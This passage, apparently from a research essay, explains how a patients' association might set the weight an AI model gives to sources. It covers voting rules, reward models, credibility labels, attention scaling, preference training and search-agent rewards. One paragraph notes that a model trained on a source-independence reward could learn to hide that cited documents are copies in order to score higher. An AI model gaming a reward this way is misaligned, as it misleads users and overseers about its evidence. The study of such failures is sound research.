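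Something similar happens on X. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the Community Notes model on 212.9 million ratings, giving each rater and note two viewpoint numbers. The first corresponded roughly to left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, mainly because notes about COVID and the war in Ukraine had the most extreme values. To check that the second number wasn't an artefact, they predicted ratings that the model hadn't seen. Adding it cut the error by 6 percent, while adding a third number cut it by only 0.3 percent.

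Andreou and Sirivianos also hid all the COVID and Ukraine notes, learned each rater's position from other topics, and found that these positions helped predict how raters judged the hidden notes. This is good evidence for a second kind of disagreement that carries over between topics but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the disagreement is about institutions.

The second line affects what gets published. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5 percent of those near the middle of the second line and 11.7 percent of those furthest from it. A model with one line records the unpublished notes as mildly divisive and not very helpful, but doesn't record that people at one end of the second line support them. Adding the second line wouldn't be enough to get these notes published, because their intercepts stay low. Somebody has to decide whether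 a note, or a source, must win agreement across both divisions or only one.

A small association might never detect a second division among its members from their ratings. Even with some 7,000 notes, Wojcik and colleagues found in 2022 that a second factor barely improved their predictions, so they left it out. Asking members directly whether they trust official bodies would be more reliable than inferring it from their ratings.

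### What group-aware consensus does to a minority's source

Polis has a different rule for finding common ground. For each opinion group *g* and statement *c*, it estimates the probability that a member of the group agrees, then multiplies the estimates together:

$$C(c)=\prod_{g}\frac{1+N_{\text{agree}}(g,c)}{2+N(g,c)}$$

Here $N(g,c)$ is the number of votes on the statement within the group, and $N_{\text{agree}}(g,c)$ is how many of them were "agree". The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted. The result is high only if every group tends to agree. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that develops Polis, says in *Group Informed Consensus* that even one small group united against a statement can keep its score low.

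Suppose Polis has found the same eighty and twenty members, and they vote on whether each source is a good guide to side effects.

| Source | Agree, of 80 | Agree, of 20 | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Forum | 8 | 20 | 28% | 0.10 |
| Leaflet | 60 | 15 | 75% | 0.54 |

The twenty have blocked the newspaper, which a simple majority would have imposed on them, but the eighty have also blocked the forum. The rule protects a minority from a source it distrusts but does very little for a source that only the minority trusts. If the association filled its assistant's source list from the top of this table, people with severe exhaustion would get a leaflet that calls fatigue rare.

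Polis can pick out the minority's source from the same votes with its "representativeness" score, which divides the estimated chance of agreement inside a group by the chance outside it. For the forum, the estimated chance is about 0.95 among the twenty and about 0.11 among the eighty, so somebody in the smaller group is nearly nine times as likely to agree. Organisers who look beyond the consensus ranking would see that the forum matters a great deal to one group.

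All of these numbers depend on how the software draws the groups. If it had split the hundred members so that each half contained forty of the newspaper's supporters and ten of its opponents, the newspaper's score would have been 0.62 instead of 0.04. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges this, and says on its *Opinion Group* page that there is no one "right way" to detect the groups and that organisers can define them by answers to hand-picked statements. That seems better for the association, which could group members by their answers to "Has the tablet kept you off work?" so that the people with the most at stake aren't absorbed into a larger group.

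### The voting rule hidden in ordinary training

If the association instead trained a reward model on members' choices between pairs of answers, it would still face the problem of combining judgments, because the training has a voting rule built into it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified the rule. They call anything that affects people's choices but doesn't reach the reward model "hidden context". Whether a member has had side effects is hidden context if the training data contains only the answers and the winner. They proved that, when this happens, the standard method ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule known from social choice theory, which studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. For an answer *a* among a set of answers $\mathcal{A}$, the count is

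$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers *a* to *b*. It's the answer's average win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs of answers drawn evenly at random, so a real reward model would follow the rule only approximately.

An average win rate doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. For the few who need the grant, knowing about it determines whether they can afford to go. Each comparison counts as one win or one loss, so the reward model learns to score answers higher when they leave out the grant. In the same way,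 members who feel fine could remove the forum from the association's answers without meaning any harm.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone, however many it collects, because comparisons don't show how strongly people feel. The association would have to ask about that, or at least record who has had side effects.

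The Borda count can also overrule a majority because of an answer that hardly anyone wants. Suppose sixty members like forum-first answers best, then leaflet-first, then newspaper-first, and forty like leaflet-first answers best, then newspaper-first, then forum-first. Forum-first answers win 60 percent of comparisons against either rival. Leaflet-first answers win only 40 percent against forum-first answers but all of those against newspaper-first answers, so they come top with an average of 70 percent. Without the newspaper-first answers, forum-first answers would win 60 to 40. Whoever writes the candidate answers can therefore influence the result, perhaps without knowing it. People who understand the rule can also gain by misreporting their preferences.

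Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which half of the judgments were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was more harmless, without telling the model which was which. In one version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for the two combined. A similar drop in the association's data would be a sign that its members want different things. People would still have to settle that conflict themselves.

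### Dividing a total among sources

All the rules so far produce rankings, but an assistant that draws on several sources needs proportions. In social choice theory, *portioning* means dividing a fixed total among options according to what people want. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using it to decide what goes into an AI system. Stakeholders would say what mix of data types or sources they want, and a rule would combine their preferences into a single mix, which could serve as a target for the dataset or as a set of weights.

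Averaging is the simplest such rule. Suppose the eighty members who feel fine would give the leaflet 60 percent of the weight on side effects, the newspaper 30 and the forum 10. The twenty with severe exhaustion would give the leaflet 20, the newspaper 10 and the forum 70. Averaged over all hundred members, the leaflet gets 52, the newspaper 26 and the forum 22.

Unlike a consensus rule, this lets a fifth of the members direct a fifth of the total, so the forum keeps a substantial share even though most people would hardly use it. Bachmann and colleagues discuss a general version of this idea, *proportionality*, in which a group that makes up a given percentage of stakeholders should be able to influence at least that percentage of decisions. They also suggest letting people veto types of data they consider harmful. The association could use such a veto to keep out advertisements for supplements.

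A member can shift an average by exaggerating, for example by asking for the forum to get 100 percent when they want it to get 30. Medians are harder to shift this way, and Bachmann and colleagues recommend median-based rules for setting single thresholds. Medians work less well for shares, because the median shares may not add up to 100 percent. If three members each want to give everything to a different source, the median share of every source is zero.

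Portioning also makes no sense for some questions. A recommended dose, for example, can't be 78 percent the regulator's figure and 22 percent the forum's. For questions with a factual answer, Bachmann and colleagues point to *epistemic voting*, which treats each vote as an imperfect report of the truth and looks for the rule most likely to recover it. This approach suits questions about dosage, but portioning still works for deciding how much of an answer to give to people's experiences.

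Even there, somebody has to decide what each source gets a share of. If 22 percent of the fetched passages came from the forum and those passages all described the same exhaustion, the forum could have far more than 22 percent of the influence, because models respond strongly to repetition.

Bachmann and colleagues want collective decisions throughout development on whether to build a system, on its data, labels, design, objectives and fine-tuning, on whether to release it, and on which documents it may fetch once it's running. An association that rents a finished model has missed most of these, but it can still help choose which documents the model may fetch and perhaps how it is fine-tuned. It can't hold a vote for every question, so it has to decide in advance what mix of sources to use for each kind of question.

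The paper also proposes ways to check whether such a vote helped. One is to compare the system's answers with those it would have given without any input from stakeholders. If every member prefers the answer given without that input, the procedure has failed. Another, called *participation*, requires that nobody end up worse off for having stated a preference. The association could run these tests on a sample of questions, but the paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

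### Who belongs, and who counts for more

Each of these calculations starts from a list of people. Patients who found the tablet unbearable know the most about severe side effects, but they may have stopped taking it and let their membership lapse, so the association's list could miss them. The list also leaves out carers and people who have just received a prescription. Bachmann and colleagues define stakeholders as everyone a system affects, including the public at large, but they don't say how to find them.

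One community's judgments can also be imposed on another. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (2023) found that only 12 language editions had a perennial sources list in May 2023, and that editors were actively maintaining six of them. The Persian list had 14 sources. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) used the English list as ground truth for modeling reliability across many languages because it was by far the most extensive. That's reasonable for research, but a model trained this way would give readers in other languages the trust judgments of the English edition's editors.

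Rules that look neutral can shrink a community further. In 2022, Community Notes ignored raters who matched the eventual verdict on fewer than 66 percent of the notes it checked. Together with a similar filter for people who wrote poor notes, this removed about half of all raters and ratings. The filters were meant to keep out careless and malicious users, but in a patients' association the same rater filter could remove a member with a real but rare reaction to a drug.

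The people who remain don't take part equally either. Andreou and Sirivianos found a Gini coefficient of 0.718 for the number of ratings per rater, where 0 means that everyone rates equally often and 1 means that one person does all the rating. Small languages are short of raters. The median note in Greek script had 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall, and X published 7.76 percent of Greek notes, compared with 10.85 percent overall. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.68 percent, so the rule doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

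Many voting rules are designed to satisfy *anonymity*, which means that the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote. Such rules can't give more weight to the people whom an answer affects most. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is right for AI systems, because these systems affect some people much more than others. They would let each group's weight vary from one decision to the next and have a democratic body set it, perhaps a council with expert advisers.

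The effect of giving some members extra weight depends on the rule. If each of the twenty members with severe exhaustion counted twice, the newspaper's average rating would fall from 0.8 to 0.67, below the leaflet's 0.7. The same change would raise the forum's share in the portioning example from 22 to 30. It wouldn't change the intercepts in the simple bridging example, because that calculation already gives the two camps equal weight.

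The case for giving affected people extra weight is strongest when their experience has taught them things that others don't know. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which develops ways for the public to steer AI, helped three groups write principles for an assistant and used Polis's group-aware consensus to choose among them. One group was made up of people returning to society after long prison sentences. *Community Models*, CIP's report on the work, says they wanted the assistant to send people to a lawyer before a parole officer, and they knew that therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear. CIP thinks a panel of outside experts would probably have missed this judgment about which sources to trust.

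But someone who is badly affected can still be wrong, for example about how common the exhaustion is. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. It would be sensible to give the twenty extra weight on how much space the forum's experiences get, but no extra weight on dosage.

### One compromise or several sets of weights

The association could also keep separate weights for members with severe side effects and members without them, and let each person choose which to use. This approach has some indirect support from the earlier finding that models trained for one online community did better than models trained for many.

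Separate weights make the most sense when people differ because their circumstances differ and when one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else. For example, if someone deciding whether to ask her doctor about exhaustion reads more from the forum than her neighbour does, neither is worse off. A compromise between them might give one too many forum posts and the other too few.

Other answers have to be the same for everyone. If a hospital uses an assistant to decide which patients to see first, somebody has to choose one set of weights for all of them. CIP came to a similar view after its three groups wrote their principles and then made little use of the resulting chatbots. It argues that anyone can already instruct a personal chatbot to suit themselves, so collective decisions are more useful in schools, hospitals and courts, where no individual controls the system. The evidence is limited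 to three small trials and CIP's own interpretation of them, but it gives the association reason not to expect much enthusiasm for a jointly chosen assistant that members use alone.

Giving each group its own source weights works poorly for questions of fact. The right dose of a drug can depend on a patient's body weight or kidney function, but not on which sources she trusts. If a forum recommended half the right dose, an assistant that repeated this advice to people who trust the forum would fail them.

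Splitting the members also leaves less data for each group. Three hundred people in five groups average sixty people each, and incomplete forms would reduce the data further. The association could borrow the penalty from Community Notes, start every group from the common weights on side effects, and move a group away from them only as its own ratings accumulate. A group of fifteen would then get almost the same sources as everyone else until it had rated enough of them to show that it differs.

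## How can training change the weight a model gives to a source?

Suppose the association has chosen numerical weights that make the leaflet decisive on dosage and give the forum a lot of influence on side effects. The model in its assistant still has the source preferences it got from its developer. Since 2024, researchers have been trying to change such preferences by labelling documents, adjusting attention or training on chosen examples.

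### A standard for combining sources

It's hard to judge these methods without knowing what correct weighting would look like. For yes-or-no questions of fact, probability theory supplies a standard. If a source is right with probability *r*, its evidence is worth its *log-odds*:

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

The log-odds of independent sources add up, with a plus sign for each source that answers yes and a minus sign for each that answers no. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) base their tests of language models on this rule.

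Suppose that, according to the leaflet, the tablet causes fatigue in no more than one patient in ten, but forum users say it affects more. If leaflets are right 80 percent of the time on such questions, the leaflet's answer has a weight of 1.39. If each forum user is right 60 percent of the time, each user's answer has a weight of 0.41. Three users have a combined weight of 1.22, slightly less than the leaflet's, so the leaflet has a 54 percent chance of being right. A fourth user raises the forum's total to 1.62 and lowers the leaflet's chance to 44 percent.

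But if the four posts are copies of a single post, they have a combined weight of 0.41, and the leaflet has a 73 percent chance of being right. A model that can't recognise copies will get this question wrong even if it has learned the right weight for every source.

Copies are common in real searches. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All 256 had passed an automatic correctness check, but 33.2 percent cited several web pages that traced back to the same original evidence.

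The rule assumes that both answers were equally likely at the start and that the sources make their mistakes independently. Forum users read each other's posts, and many of them joined because they felt ill, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Four of them provide more evidence than one user but less than four independent users, and calculating exactly how much requires data on how often they err together.

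The association also can't feed its members' ratings directly into the formula. A source that is right half the time has log-odds of zero, and one that is right less often counts as evidence for the opposite answer. If members rate the forum 0.1 on dosage, they mean the assistant should ignore it, but the formula would turn that rating into −2.20 and treat every forum post as strong evidence for the opposite answer. The association would have to ask how often each source is right, or check its record. The standard also applies only to facts, so it can't settle how much of an answer should describe people's experiences.

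### Writing the weight next to the document

The most direct method is to label each document and train the model to use the label. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* with models that are now several generations old, but their method is still the clearest available.

The researchers started with existing datasets of questions, answers and documents. A search program scored how well each document, or each sentence, matched the question, and they sorted the scores into high, medium and low "credibility". They then gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and asked it to write an explanation that referred to the labels. They replaced the original answers with these explanations and fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral 7B to write them when given only the question and the labelled documents.

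One of their tests was a multiple-choice news quiz with four options per question. Three quarters of the articles were fakes that supported a wrong option, and the researchers labelled these fakes as low in credibility. The figures are the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Documents without labels | Labels, no training | Labels and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9 | 21.3 | 44.2 |
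| Llama 2 13B | 20.4 | 22.7 | 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4 | 31.5 | 61.3 |

Without labels, all three models did worse than random guessing because the fakes led them towards wrong answers. Labels alone barely helped the two Llama models.

Only part of the improvement came from learning to read labels. Pan and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on the same questions with plain answers and no labels. When they gave that model labelled documents in the quiz, it scored 38.3 percent, about six points below the model trained with labels. The gap was much larger on a set of questions that required combining several documents, where the model trained without labels scored 33.4 percent and the model trained with them scored 57.8 percent.

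The most encouraging result for a community is that the models followed the labels in the quiz even though the labels had meant something different in training. In training, "high" meant that a document matched the question, but in the quiz it also depended on who had published the article. The models had apparently learned something general about deferring to the label. That suggests the association could supply its own labels, with the forum marked low on dosage and high on side effects.

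It would still need a rule for combining its trust in a source with other considerations. For their tests, Pan and colleagues graded relevance *R* and source reliability *S* from 1 to 3, took a point off relevance for each set period *h* that had passed since publication (*T* is the document's age), and used whichever grade was lower:

$$\text{credibility}=\min\big(\max(R-\lfloor T/h\rfloor,\,1),\;S\big)$$

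Taking the minimum keeps a document's relevance or newness from making up for an untrusted source. A forum post that answers a dosage question perfectly would still get the lowest label, which is what the association wants.

The method depends heavily on accurate labels. On one difficult set of questions, the trained 7B model answered 34.0 percent correctly with the search program's labels and 62.6 percent when the researchers marked exactly the passages that contained the evidence. Community members' labels might be more or less accurate than a search program's. Pan and colleagues also suggest customising credibility to suit a user's interests or to favour an organisation's private documents over public ones, but they give only a few worked examples and no measurements.

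Researchers later looked for ways to produce the labels without people. *CrEst* (2025) estimates a document's credibility by weak supervision, which combines many noisy signals into one label. This saves labour, but it doesn't help a community whose purpose is to supply the judgment itself.

Training with a three-level credibility label rewards a model for preferring "high" to "low", but doesn't teach it how many independent low-credibility documents should outweigh one high-credibility document.

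### Turning down attention

In *CrAM*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed the model's attention while it was answering, without changing its parameters. They first had to find the attention heads that affected the answer, because the amount of attention a document gets is a poor guide to its influence.

The researchers took questions whose input included one fake article supporting a wrong answer, and recorded the probability the model gave that answer. Then they cut one attention head's attention to the fake article to zero and recorded the probability again. The head's score was the size of the drop. They averaged each head's score over 100 questions, ranked the heads, and used another 100 questions to decide how many of the top heads to adjust. Most heads scored close to zero.

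In the chosen heads, they multiplied the attention to each token *j* by the credibility of the document that it came from, then rescaled the results to add up to one:

$$\alpha^*_{ij}=\frac{\alpha_{ij}\,\bar s_j}{\sum_w \alpha_{iw}\,\bar s_w},\qquad \bar s_j=\frac{s_d-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

Here $s_d$ is the score of document *d*, which contains token *j*, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among the documents in the input. Tokens outside the documents, such as those in the question, keep a multiplier of 1.

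With four genuine Wikipedia passages, Llama 3 8B answered 64.3 percent of one set of trivia questions correctly. Adding one fake article reduced this to 36.8 percent. Stating each document's credibility in the prompt raised the score to 53.5 percent. Deng and colleagues raised it to 64.4 percent, about the same as without the fake article, by scaling the attention in selected attention heads. Scaling every head gave only 51.5 percent. Their method also beat Pan and colleagues' model, which was built on Llama 2 13B, with one, two or three fake articles in the input.

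Those scores were ideal because the researchers knew which article was fake and gave it 1 and the others 10. When GPT-3.5 guessed the credibility scores instead, the result was 62.2 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for discarding documents with low scores.

The formula rescales the scores in each input to run from 0 to 1, which causes a problem that a test with one obvious fake wouldn't reveal. Suppose the association trusts the leaflet at 0.9, the newspaper at 0.8 and the forum at 0.7. The multipliers become 1, 0.5 and 0, so the forum gets no attention from the chosen heads, although members trust it nearly as much as the leaflet. The same forum post would keep half its attention if a website with a score of 0.5 were also in the input. A community would need to replace this step with fixed multipliers and then test the method again. Copies are a problem here too, because each copy of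 a post gets its own attention and its own multiplier.

An association that rents a commercial model normally can't access its attention heads, but it may still be able to change which documents the model receives. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's search score by a reliability figure for its type of source, which requires no training. In a small trial on 120 health documents, this let through fewer planted documents than ranking by similarity alone. But the trial assumed that the system could recognise planted documents by their type of source, and a convincing fake leaflet would get past it.

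### Training on pairs of answers

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, is a form of fine-tuning that works from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Each pair has a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. If $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and $\pi_0$ the probability that it gave before training started, the quantity to minimise is

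$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. The result falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

To teach source weights this way, the association could write pairs of answers to the same question about dosage, with the same documents and nearly the same wording, where one answer gives the leaflet's figure and the other gives the forum's. It would mark the answer that follows the leaflet as preferred. In half of the pairs, it would swap the names on the two documents so that the model couldn't learn to favour a particular figure. For questions about side effects, it would more often mark the answer that follows the forum as preferred.

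In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with online shops. They invented pairs of shop names, such as Kelto and Varnis, and trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of choices between two products. The preferred choice was always the product that better met the buyer's request. The researchers varied only how often the better product carried Kelto's name. Afterwards, they showed the models products that met the request equally well.

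| Share of training pairs with the target shop's name on the better product | How often models chose an invented target shop | How often models chose Amazon over a rival |
|---|---|---|
| No training | about 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |
| 50% | 49.4–51.0% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |

Song and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence that training can move a source preference in a chosen direction. Training created preferences for shops the models had never seen, removed an existing preference for Amazon, and reversed it. The models ended up picking each shop at close to its share of the training examples, so a community might be able to set a preference by choosing the mix of its examples. But the experiment tested only three mixes, and how often a model picks a shop isn't the same as how much weight it gives the shop as evidence.

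The result should also worry anyone who collects ratings. Nobody told the models to favour a shop, and the shop's name never determined which product was better. The models learned the preference because the name happened to appear with good products. In the same way, if the answers that draw on the forum happen to be badly written, members who vote for clear writing could train their assistant to distrust the forum.

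A strong preference can make a model overlook what a source offers. Song and colleagues also ran ordinary searches with 12 models, most of them recent, in which products, hotels and papers differed in how many of the user's requirements they met. The researchers looked at cases where the models chose just one of two items. When the item that met fewer requirements came from a source the models favoured and the better item came from one they avoided, they typically took the worse item 68 percent of the time. When the sources were swapped, they took it about 2 percent of the time. An assistant trained too hard to favour the leaflet might cite it on daily life with exhaustion, which it covers almost not at all.

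The DPO experiments covered only shopping, so they don't show whether a model can learn to favour a source on one topic and discount it on another, as it must to match the association's weights.

### Weighing a source against what the model already believes

Before a model reads a source, it already gives each possible answer some probability, based on its earlier training or on other documents. By the log-odds rule, if the model gives its current answer a probability *p* and a source with reliability *r* contradicts it, the model should change its answer only when *r* is greater than *p*. A source that is right 75 percent of the time should change an answer the model gives a 70 percent probability, but not one it gives 80 percent.

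Yang and Yeung tried to train Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, to follow reliable sources and reject unreliable ones. They began with a common kind of training that rewards a model for keeping its answer under mere pressure and for changing it when a source gives grounds. The reward never depends on whether the source is reliable. As they gave more weight to changing the answer, the model went from never following a reliable source to following it 97 percent of the time, while its rate of rejecting a source no better than a coin toss fell from 85 percent to zero. The model had become easier to persuade but no better at telling reliable sources from useless ones. Before this training, it had followed the reliable source 67 percent of the time and rejected the useless one 52 percent of the time, which is better than the results at either extreme.

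*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test for this failure. The test would give a model the same question with a verified correction, with a plausible but false one, and with too little evidence to decide. It would then count both the right and the wrong changes to the model's answer.

Yang and Yeung addressed this with training examples in which each source stated how often it was right. The examples covered many combinations of *r* and *p*, so the same source was worth believing in some cases and not in others. After DPO on these examples, the model made the correct decision 84 percent of the time, up from 64 percent. It required a more reliable source when it was surer of its own answer, and it was less influenced by prestige. It resisted a "senior expert" with a stated accuracy of 50 percent in 85 percent of cases, compared with 44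 percent before training. A second preference method worked about as well, and so did DPO on Llama 3.1 8B.

Yang and Yeung's model failed to learn by imitating the correct answers, getting only 50 percent of decisions right. This seems to conflict with the results of Pan and colleagues, whose models did learn by imitation. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed, though nobody has run both methods on the same task. Pan's models only had to favour a high label over a low one, and the explanations they copied included the reasoning, whereas Yang and Yeung's model had to compare two quantities.

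The trained model also had limits that matter for a community. It handled percentages well, but its accuracy fell to 43 percent when a source described itself as correct in "about 3 of 4" cases. More seriously, it relied too heavily on sources' claims about their own reliability. When Yang and Yeung showed it an independent audit of a source's reliability and then had the source claim a different figure, the trained model acted on the audit only 25 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the untrained model.

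The association's weights are a kind of independent audit. A model trained like this could ignore them if a supplement seller's website claimed to be 95 percent accurate. Yang and Yeung think fixing this would require training examples in which audits and claims conflict. The association could also remove such claims from documents and insert its own figure where the model was trained to find one, though this is untested.

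### Teaching a model to discount copies

Schuster and colleagues tried to reduce the repetition bias they had measured by using a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output. The "teacher" was Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, with its parameters frozen. The "student" was the same model with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters that training adjusts while the original ones stay fixed.

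The student saw each conflict twice. In one version, *U*, each of the two sources had a single table. In the other, *R*, one of the tables appeared again. The teacher saw only *U*. Training then minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(U)\big)+(1-\lambda)\,D_{KL}\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(R)\big),\qquad \lambda=0.2$$

where $f_t$ and $f_s$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to the two answers. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The part with *U* keeps the student close to its old behaviour when nothing repeats. The part with *R*, which counts four times as much, penalises it for reacting to the repeated table.

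Suppose the teacher gives the leaflet's answer a probability of 0.7. The student also gives it 0.7 when each document appears once, but only 0.4 when a forum post appears twice. The divergence between teacher and student is zero in the first case and 0.184 in the second, so the loss is 0.8 × 0.184, or about 0.147. Training can reduce this loss only by raising the 0.4 towards 0.7.

The researchers trained the student on newspapers and named people, then trained it for 200 final steps on the *U* part alone to restore its original preferences. They tested it on government agencies and social media users that it hadn't seen. They also added a prompt about credibility. Across seven training runs, the effect of repetition in conflicts between a government source and an unattributed one fell on average from 45.9 to 9.55 percentage points. The model kept 21.5 points of its original 29.6-point preference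 for the government source. Against social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

That's a large improvement, and it carried over to new types of source. But the test used tidy tables and exact copies. Schuster and colleagues point out that just deleting duplicates would have worked here, though it would be much harder with real documents that repeat each other in different words.

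After training, the model's response to two independent users with separate but identical tables moved closer to its response to two users named above one table, which had been weak from the start. By the log-odds standard, a second independent user should add as much as the first, while a copy should add nothing. The training examples contained copies but no real corroboration, so nothing in them trained the model to distinguish the two.

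The method also preserves the teacher's preferences, so the association would be making the developer's ranking of sources more stable. The association could instead replace the teacher's probabilities with targets calculated from its own source weights. If a leaflet weighted at 80 percent contradicted one forum user weighted at 60 percent, the target would be 73 percent for the leaflet, however many times the user's post appeared. If a second, independent user agreed with the first, the target would be 64 percent. Schuster and colleagues didn't test this version, but it would require only different target numbers.

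### Rewarding search agents for how they use sources

Since 2025, much of the work on training has moved to *search agents*, models that decide what to look up and when to stop. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that earn a higher reward. *SOAR* (2026) argues that a reward that depends only on the final answer can't distinguish an answer based on evidence from one the model already remembered.

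Zhao and colleagues built a reward that depends on the sources. A reward model reads the question, all the documents that the search found, and the answer with its citations. It then goes through a series of checks and stops at the first failure:

1. Does a central claim cite a relevant document?
2. Do at least two cited sources support it?
3. Do those sources rest on independent evidence?
4. If the documents conflict, does the answer notice?
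5. Does it say which source holds which view, or, where the sources agree, avoid overstating the agreement?
6. Where the sources conflict, does it weigh their authority, how recent they are and whether they're internally consistent?

An answer's label is the number of the check it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. The reward is the label minus one, divided by six. This method comes closer to the log-odds standard than the other methods do because it does not count copies of one source as separate sources.

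To test it, Zhao and colleagues fixed the search results and trained Qwen3 8B only on how it used them. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers. On 512 questions, the average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers that reached the fifth check rose from 19.1 to 40.2 percent, so most answers still failed before that point. The reward also did not depend on whether the answer was correct, so a model could learn to use its sources well and still give a wrong answer, such as an incorrect dose.

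Training on this reward could teach a model to present copied documents as independent sources. If every document comes from the same original, no honest answer can score above 3, so a higher score means that either the judge made a mistake or the model learned to hide the copying. Zhao and colleagues sort their test questions to check for this.

The sixth check is where a community could have an influence. Each document arrives with an authority level, and the association could substitute its own level for the topic in question. *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026) offers an even simpler place to put it. That system trains a small model to send each query to suitable agents, and part of its reward is a weighted sum:

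$$R_{\text{con}}=\alpha\cdot\text{Rel}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{Trust}$$

Another language model currently scores how relevant the agents' findings are and how trustworthy their sources are. Members' ratings could replace the trust score without any other changes. But adding the two scores lets high relevance make up for low trust. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a perfectly relevant forum post about dosage with a trust score of 0.1 would score 0.55, more than half the maximum. The minimum rule that Pan and colleagues used would keep the post at the bottom, so it's safer for dosage.

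### Whose weights the experiments used

The methods give the model a weight in different ways, but in each of these experiments someone other than a community supplied the weight.

| Work | Where the weights came from |
|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | A search program's relevance scores in training, plus dates and the researchers' grading of sources in tests |
| Deng and colleagues | Scores set by the researchers, or ratings by GPT-3.5 |
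| Song and colleagues | How often the researchers put a shop's name on the better product |
| Yang and Yeung | Reliability figures that the researchers wrote into the examples |
| Schuster and colleagues | The preferences that the model already had |
| Zhao and colleagues | Examples that the researchers built to pass or fail particular checks |

None of the six trained a model on weights that a community had chosen and then measured whether the model followed them, though other work may have. The title of *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) suggests a similar study, but its experiments use artificial contradictions built on public question sets.

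The missing experiment wouldn't be especially difficult. The association could collect its members' judgments on each source and topic, turn them into training pairs with invented facts, and fine-tune a small open model. It could use Schuster and colleagues' measure to compare the model's source preferences before and after training, on topics and documents that weren't in the training data. It should also train a second copy on the same judgments shuffled among the sources. If both copies changed in the same way, the training would have altered the model's general willingness to believe documents, and the members' judgments would have made no difference.

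## Can community ratings of answers teach a model which sources to use?

Judging every source on every topic is tedious, and the association's members might prefer to rate the assistant's answers as they read them. A rating takes a second, and several hundred members would soon supply thousands. But members who rate answers don't state how far to trust the forum on side effects, so the model has to infer that in training from which answers they liked.

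### Turning ratings into a reward

A plan for this kind of training already exists for Community Notes. Li and colleagues, several of whom work on the programme, call it *reinforcement learning from community feedback*, or RLCF. Their 2025 paper gives the steps:

1. Train a reward model to predict how different types of rater would judge a new note.
2. Combine the predicted ratings into an expected note intercept, the bridging score that Community Notes already uses.
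3. Fine-tune the model that writes the notes, with the expected score as its reward.

Suppose the assistant writes two drafts about side effects, one based on the newspaper and one that adds the forum's accounts. The reward model predicts that the newspaper draft would get 0.9 from the eighty members who feel fine and 0.2 from the twenty with severe exhaustion, while the forum draft would get 0.7 and 0.8. Averaged over all hundred members, the newspaper draft scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.72. The simplified bridging calculation takes the midpoint between the two groups, so the forum draft scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.55, and training would push the assistant towards it.

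Predicting each camp's ratings before combining them would let the association see which camps would object to a draft, and change the rule for combining ratings without collecting new ones.

RLCF was only a proposal in 2025, and Li and colleagues reported no model trained this way. Their reward doesn't score sources separately, so a source affects it only by changing how people rate the whole note. They do suggest letting raters explain their ratings in their own words, which can identify a faulty source when a number can't. Their example is a rater who finds that "the cited statistic feels outdated".

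### What AI-written notes have achieved

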